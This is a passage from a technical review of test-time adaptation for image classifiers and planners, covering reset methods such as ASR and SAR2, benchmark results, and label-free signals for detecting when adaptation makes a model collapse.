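where r₀ is the minimum share and λ is a constant. ASR starts with the layers closest to the output, where earlier research found that the damage from wrong labels begins. In a network with 15 layers and a share of 0.5, it resets the last eight.

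ASR also adds a Fisher penalty, but its penalty pulls important parameters towards an average of their earlier adapted values instead of their source values. The penalty grows with the share of images for which the source and adapted models predict different classes. The table gives accuracy on CCC in per cent for the batch-normalised ResNet-50.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
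| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ETA | 43.2 | 19.0 | 0.3 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ETA with RDumb | 49.5 | 39.4 | 9.8 |
| ETA with ASR | 51.2 | 41.9 | 17.1 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID with RDumb | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

ASR's advantage over RDumb is about 2 to 3 points on Easy and Medium and about 7 on Hard. Lim and colleagues chose ASR's settings on a small part of a CCC-Hard stream, so the comparison on Hard may favour it. With ViT-B-16, ROID with ASR did worse than REM, the ranked entropy method by Han and colleagues, on Easy (61.5% against 66.2%) and Medium (53.6% against 58.0%), but better on Hard (28.1% against 11.0%).

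Lim and colleagues also tested ASR with parts removed on one set of CCC streams. On Hard, the full method with ROID reached 21.4% accuracy. Replacing the adaptive timing with a reset every 20,000 steps lowered this to 17.2%, and resetting all layers each time, instead of sparing the early ones, lowered it to 16.0%. Sparing the early layers may help because damage starts near the output, or because the early layers hold more useful learning. Resetting an equal share of layers nearest the input would help distinguish these explanations.

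ASR's success also does not show that prediction concentration identifies collapse accurately. When Lim and colleagues lowered the threshold so that the method more often reset models that were adapting correctly, accuracy improved. Resetting a model can therefore help even when it is adapting correctly, perhaps because the reset interrupts a run of biased updates.

Resetting a model late recovers only part of the lost accuracy. When Niu and colleagues added SAR's emergency reset to Tent on images sorted by class, the group-normalised ResNet's average accuracy rose from 22.0% to 26.1%, still below the source model's 30.6%. The reset triggers only when entropy is extremely low, and by then the network has already mislabelled many images. An accurate network that is very confident on easy images could also trigger it.

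### The price of stability on long streams

SAR was designed to avoid batch normalisation, but most of the CCC results come from networks that use it. Niu and colleagues used networks with group and layer normalisation, and ran through the 15 corruptions at severity 5 with all images sorted by class and no scheduled resets. Their results follow, in per cent.

| Method | ResNet-50, group normalisation | ViT-Base |
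|---|---|---|
| Source model | 30.6 | 29.9 |
| Tent | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| EATA | 23.1 | 15.7 |
| DeYO | 9.7 | 43.2 |
| SAR | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ROID | 39.6 | 56.8 |
| SAR2 | 49.3 | 63.4 |

With the ResNet, DeYO's accuracy fell from 46.1% on the third corruption to 0.4% on the fifth and never recovered. Removing doubtful images still left enough biased updates to make the model collapse eventually. SAR2 had the highest average accuracy for both networks, but neither this test nor CCC compares it with ASR.

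The main tradeoff for SAR2's stability is extra computation. To process 50,000 images with the ResNet, Tent took 110 seconds, SAR 115 and SAR2 226. A version of SAR2 that also filters images for the feature penalties took 163 seconds and lost 0.4 points on mixed corruptions. The gap between SAR and Tent can be larger. On ViT-Base and different hardware, Chen and colleagues measured 382 seconds for SAR, 280 for DeYO and 193 for both Tent and ZeroSiam.

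SAR2 and ZeroSiam need little extra memory. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, SAR2's bank holds about 2 million numbers and ZeroSiam's predictor about 4.2 million. EATA needs a set of images from the original distribution, 2,000 in these tests, to estimate which parameters matter. Someone deploying the model may not have these images. ASR has to keep the source model and run it on every batch alongside the adapted one.

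Class imbalance creates a different problem for SAR2, which makes no updates until its bank contains centroids for 100 classes. With that setting, a network with ten classes would never adapt, and a network with 1,000 classes might run for a long time without adapting in a place like a bus depot, where most images would come from a few classes.

Frequent full resets reduce plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times and compared accuracy on the first and last rounds. ROID's accuracy rose from 35.6% to 35.8% with RDumb, from 35.3% to 38.0% without resets, and from 35.7% to 43.0% with ASR, which keeps part of what the model has learned. Resetting on a fixed schedule can also lower accuracy when the timing of the shifts is unpredictable. On a CCC-Hard stream in which each corruption lasted a random number of batches, RDumb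 lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%.

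## Estimating failure without labels

A reset helps most just before serious damage begins, but an operator without labels cannot measure accuracy to tell when that is. Hwang and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate accuracy under shift from the model's confidence, after calibrating it to match accuracy on labelled source data. Adaptation can destroy this match. In *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), fast updates on a stream with imbalanced classes made a vision transformer collapse in two of three runs. Its confidence and accuracy differed by an average of 73 percentage points across all three runs.

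### Predicting accuracy before the first update

*MORPHEUS* (Danilowski, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) predicts a model's accuracy after adaptation without adapting it. The method runs the source model once on the unlabelled images and computes either the average entropy of the predictions or five statistics of the features. The statistics come from research on neural collapse, the regular arrangement of features late in training. One measures the distance between each class's average features and the head's weight vector for that class. The five statistics require class labels, so the method uses the source model's predictions instead.

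A random forest, which averages many decision trees, predicts each adaptation method's accuracy from these inputs. The operator then uses the method with the highest predicted accuracy. Training the forest requires labeled data from other shifts, because someone has to run every method on those shifts and measure its accuracy.

The main test used ViT-Base on ImageNet-C at severity 5, with 6,400 images per corruption and nine adaptation methods. In each of three different splits, the forest learned from five corruption types and predicted accuracy on the other ten. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that the predictions explain.

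| | Feature statistics | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| Root-mean-square error (points) | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Mean accuracy of the chosen methods (%) | 64.1 | 65.1 |

The feature statistics predicted accuracy much better, but entropy led to better choices of method. Choosing well depends only on how the methods are ranked. A forest that predicted each method's average accuracy from training, regardless of the images, would have an R² near zero but would always choose the method that was best on average. Here that method was probably SPA, a recent method that averaged 65.2% by itself. The entropy version matched SPA's accuracy on 12 of the 15 corruptions, so it may have learned little more than that SPA is usually best. The paper describes the entropy version as the most accurate, but SPA is slightly ahead in its table. On CIFAR-10-C, the version with feature statistics reached 78.5%,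 the same as always using DeYO.

Some methods failed in this test. On fog, Tent lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 47.3%, and both versions of MORPHEUS avoided it. But SPA beat the source model on every corruption, so not adapting was never the best choice. The published algorithm also chooses only among adaptation methods, so it can't select the unadapted model.

MORPHEUS also cannot account for the order of the images, because it computes its inputs from the whole set and so makes the same prediction for every order. On images with altered contrast, DeYO averaged 45.5% with a standard deviation of 24.7 points, and the same images could cause a catastrophic failure in one order but not in another.

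### A statistical alarm during adaptation

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed an alarm for a model that keeps changing. Let Rₖ be the error rate of the model in use at step k, and R₀ the source model's error rate on source data. The alarm should sound if, at any step t,

(1/t) Σₖ Rₖ > R₀ + ε

where ε is the tolerated increase, usually 5 percentage points. A set of 1,000 labelled source images gives an estimate of R₀. For the unlabelled stream, the method flags every prediction with a confidence below some threshold. The share of wrong predictions is then

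wrong = flagged − (flagged but right) + (wrong but not flagged)

The operator can count only the flagged predictions. Schirmer and colleagues therefore assume that, on average over the stream, the share "flagged but right" is no larger than the same share on source data plus the share "wrong but not flagged". This gives a lower bound:

wrong ≥ flagged − (flagged but right on source data)

If the method flags 45% of foggy images, and 8% of source images are flagged but classified correctly, the error rate in fog is at least 37%.

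Both shares are estimates from samples, so the method adds safety margins. For the stream, it uses a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at all steps at once with a chosen probability. The operator can check the bound after every batch without increasing the overall risk of a false alarm. In the experiments, that risk was at most 20% for the entire stream.

The guarantee covers false alarms but not missed failures. It also depends on the assumption about flagged predictions and on the images being independent of one another. Checking the assumption requires labels from the stream. Schirmer and colleagues checked it and found that it held at most of the steps for adapted models, with small violations at the start of a stream of satellite images. It failed throughout for an unadapted model under severe noise.

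After each update, the current model also classifies the labelled source images, and the method chooses a new threshold that best separates its right and wrong predictions. This may explain why the alarm can detect collapse even though a collapsed model is very confident. A model that assigns every image to one class is wrong on almost all source images, so the best threshold flags nearly every prediction. In one test, a very high learning rate made Tent collapse in this way after a few steps, and the alarm went off shortly afterwards. A model that became confidently wrong only on foggy images would be harder to detect.

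On Gaussian noise at severity 5, the alarm triggered within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison, and it did not trigger on ordinary ImageNet images. Using 100 source images instead of 1,000 made little difference, though it slightly delayed the alarm when the noise grew gradually. With T3A, which changes only the classifier head, the alarm failed under severe noise because confidence varied too little between images. Using each image's distance to the nearest class vector instead of confidence worked better.

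The alarm can be much slower after a long successful period, because it tracks the average error since the start. Suppose the error is 20% on source data and stays at 20% for 1,000 batches, then the model collapses and its error jumps to 99.9%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average passes the 25% limit 67 batches after the collapse, and any safety margin would add to the delay. If the model collapses after 10,000 batches instead, the average takes 668 batches to pass the limit.

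The alarm also does not show whether adaptation did harm, because the method compares the adapted model's error on shifted data with the source model's error on source data. Suppose the source model's error is 10% on clear images and 40% in fog. If adaptation lowers the error in fog to 25%, the alarm should still sound, because 25% is well above 10%. It should stay silent if adaptation raises the error in light fog from 11% to 14%, which is still close to 10%.

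### Disagreement under dropout

*AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) estimates an adapted model's current accuracy without source data. It creates several variants of the model using dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It then estimates the error rate as the share of images on which a variant and the full model predict different labels.

If 70% of the variants label an image "car" and 30% label it "bus", two randomly chosen variants disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If the votes are calibrated, the image has a 70% chance of showing a car and a 30% chance of showing a bus. A random variant is then wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, which is also 42%. The theory treats the full model as one more such variant.

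In a collapse, the variants make the same mistake and disagreement falls. AETTA therefore multiplies the share of disagreements, D, by a correction:

error ≈ D × (log K / E)³

Here K is the number of classes, and E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch and the variants. If predictions spread evenly over all classes, the correction is 1. If E is half its maximum, a disagreement of 10% gives an estimated error of 80%.

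The correction has the same weakness as prediction concentration, since a skewed stream also lowers E. On the earlier stream with 55% buses, a perfect classifier would have an E of about 73% of the maximum, so a disagreement of 5% would become an estimated error of 13%. The correction also cannot help if every variant gives the same label as the full model, because D is then zero.

Lee and colleagues tested AETTA with six adaptation methods, adapting to each corruption separately. Its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 5.1 points on CIFAR-10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR-100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. Estimates from the model's confidence were off by 6.4, 25.4 and 21.7 points. AETTA's largest error was 20.2 points, for EATA on CIFAR-100-C. Validation on labelled source data came closer in that case, at 10.7 points, perhaps because EATA's failure also lowered accuracy on source images.

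The estimates were still good enough for deciding when to reset the model. A rule that reset it after a sudden or sustained fall in estimated accuracy raised actual accuracy by 11.7 points. This was 3.0 points better than the best alternative, even though that method received the times when the corruption changed.

### Agreement between models

Another estimate compares the predictions of separate models. For many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on source data against their accuracy on shifted data gives points close to a straight line. The line is clearest after probit scaling, which converts an accuracy a into Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Agreement, the share of inputs to which two models give the same label, often follows a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so an operator can use it to fit the line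 and then estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its source accuracy.

If the slope is 0.75 and the intercept is 0, a source accuracy of 95% becomes 1.645 after scaling. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 1.234, and Φ(1.234) is 89%.

On some shifts, models' accuracies on source and shifted data do not fall close to a line. Before adaptation, models with source accuracies of 92% to 95% can have accuracies anywhere from 10% to 50% on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that adaptation restores the linear relationship. With Tent, R² on this noise rose from below 0.4 to almost 1 for both accuracy and agreement. Over all 15 corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, the average error of the accuracy estimates fell from 5.9 points without adaptation to 0.8 with Tent.

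They explain this with a simple case. Two classes have normally distributed features with means μ and −μ and covariance Σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ has the accuracy

Φ(θᵀμ / √(θᵀΣθ))

If a shift multiplies the means by α and the covariance by γ², the value inside Φ is multiplied by α/γ for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ. If the shift changes the direction of the means, the value falls more for some classifiers than for others, and they no longer lie on one line.

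Measurements on Gaussian noise support the explanation. Before adaptation, the class means on clean and noisy images had an average cosine similarity of 0.69. Re-estimating the batch normalisation statistics raised this to 0.99, so they then differed mainly in scale. The formula then predicted a slope of 0.751, and the measured slope was 0.758.

Adapted models can follow a line closely even when their accuracy is low. On ImageNet-C images with shot noise, they did so while being about 40 points less accurate than on source data. The line can also persist when adaptation lowers accuracy, which can help an operator detect harm.

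The effect is weaker when adaptation leaves the features misaligned. With T3A, which does not change the features, R² was 0.80 for accuracy but only 0.46 for agreement. Transformers with layer normalisation followed the lines less consistently than adapted networks with batch normalisation. Across all of ImageNet-C, re-estimating the statistics did not improve the estimates, whose error was 6.0 points before adaptation and 6.1 after.

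The line can also help with tuning. If versions of a model with different settings lie on one line, the version with the highest source accuracy should also be the best on shifted data. Kim and colleagues used this rule for Tent, and on average the chosen model was within 0.4 points of the best on CIFAR-10-C and 4.0 on ImageNet-C. When they tuned the learning rate on ImageNet-C, the gap was 9.7 points, because models with very low rates did not lie on the line.

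This approach requires several models and some source data, although 5% of the source data gave almost the same precision. It can also fail if two models collapse to predicting the same class, since they then agree on every image.

### Deciding image by image

Adaptation can make many individual results worse even when the average result is unchanged. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should This Case Be Adapted?*, studied this in segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of an image or every voxel (a small cube) of a scan. Their model adapts to one scan for a few steps and then returns to its source state.

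On heart scans from a scanner vendor absent from training, four steps of adaptation raised the average Dice score by 0.00006. Dice measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions, from 0 to 1. But 58.7% of scans got worse, by an average of 0.005, while the others improved by an average of 0.007. These changes were small, but the average would also have hidden larger ones that cancelled out.

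To measure harm within a scan, the researchers compare the source model's labels with the adapted model's and take the voxels that changed. They group neighbouring changed voxels into regions and ignore regions below a minimum size. A region is harmful if the adapted model makes more errors in it than the source model did. The harmful accepted area (HA) is

HA = voxels in harmful regions / all changed voxels

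If adaptation changes 1,000 voxels and 450 of them are in harmful regions, HA is 0.45. Computing HA requires the true labels. HA is zero if nothing changes, so a method that never adapts gets a perfect score.

The label-free predictor is fragmentation, which includes both the number of changed regions and the share of voxels that changed. Many scattered changes suggest an unstable update, while a single large changed region may be a coherent correction. The table shows the rank correlation of three signals with HA.

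| Images | Number of changed regions | Entropy | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate scans | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Heart scans | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Street scenes, small updates | 0.50 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Street scenes, large updates | −0.15 | Not reported | Not reported |

With large updates, the model relabels so much of the image that counting regions is no longer informative. Fragmentation also predicts only this local harm. None of the signals tested predicted which scans' overall Dice scores would fall.

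Wang and colleagues used fragmentation to decide, after one update, whether to undo the adaptation, keep it short or let it continue. On the heart scans, this gave an HA of 0.013, compared with 0.129 for the best fixed number of steps, and Dice barely changed. The share of scans that got worse fell from 58.7% to 20.0%, but the share that improved also fell, from 41.3% to 23.5%. Much of the benefit came from adapting fewer scans, since the rule undid adaptation for 130 of the 230.

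These results are probably too favourable, because the researchers could see the heart test data while they designed the rule. On a new set of prostate scans, the same design reduced HA from 0.228 to 0.139, but undoing adaptation for the same number of randomly chosen scans worked about as well. On another set of prostate scans, Dice was 0.739 with the rule and 0.752 with a single adaptation step. The rule needs labelled scans to set its thresholds, but can then be applied to scans without labels.

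### When a good score hides failure

Some performance measures need no labels, but a model can score well on them and still be useless. *To Route or to Adapt?* (Li, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner that generates a vehicle's path for the next eight seconds, and measured lateral offset, the furthest the path moves sideways from the direction of the starting lane. This offset is zero for a car that stays parked and can be large for one that follows a bend correctly.

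The planner has no class probabilities, so its version of Tent minimises the variance between several paths sampled for the same scene. On roads in unfamiliar areas, the adapted planner had an average offset of 3.37 m, while the unadapted planner averaged 12.4 m over eight similar sets of scenes. But the average distance between paths for different scenes had fallen from over 100 m to about 10 m. The adapted planner was producing nearly the same path for every scene, much as a collapsed classifier gives every image the same label.

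A second method, which adjusted the planner's normalisation layers according to its location, also had a low offset, but the vehicle moved forward only 12 m in eight seconds, averaging about 5 km/h. With the two methods combined, it moved 3.7 m.

The adaptation objective did not reveal the failure either. In a longer run that kept its updates from scene to scene, the variance fell from 40.6 to 0.0095 over ten passes, while the average offset rose from 4.11 m to 5.09 m. Li and colleagues recommend reporting the variance within scenes and the distance between scenes alongside the offset. The distance between scenes can also be misleading, because similar paths are correct on a long straight road.

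### Comparing the signals

Monitoring the number of classes in the predicted labels takes less computation than monitoring most of these signals. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* tracks an effective number of classes. This number fell slightly even on balanced streams, further on imbalanced ones, and sharply during collapse. A small fall is therefore not a reason to stop adapting.

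| Signal | Labels or source data needed | Earliest warning | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORPHEUS | Labelled images from other shifts | Before the first update | Failures that depend on image order |
| Risk alarm | 100 to 1,000 labelled source images | When average error passes a limit | A long good start, or confident errors only on shifted images |
| Dropout disagreement | None | When current accuracy falls | A skewed stream, or variants that share a mistake |
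| Agreement between models | Labelled source data and several models | After the models process enough shifted data | Features that stay misaligned, or models that share a mistake |
| Fragmentation | Labelled scans to set thresholds | After one update to each scan | Large updates |
| Number of predicted classes | None | When predictions concentrate | A skewed stream |
| Distance between planned paths | Typical values from a working planner | When paths become alike | Scenes that really are alike |

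Only MORPHEUS gives a warning before any update, and it requires labelled examples of similar shifts. Both signals that need neither labels nor source data work poorly on skewed streams, so an operator at a bus depot could not safely rely on either. The risk alarm is less affected because it checks the current model against labelled source images.

An accuracy estimate that is off by 5 to 10 points can reveal a collapse, but it cannot reliably detect the loss of about one point that Tent caused on mild corruptions. To detect harm, an operator also needs an estimate for the source model on the same images. Errors that affect both estimates equally would cancel in the comparison, but adaptation changes the model's confidence, so the two errors may differ.
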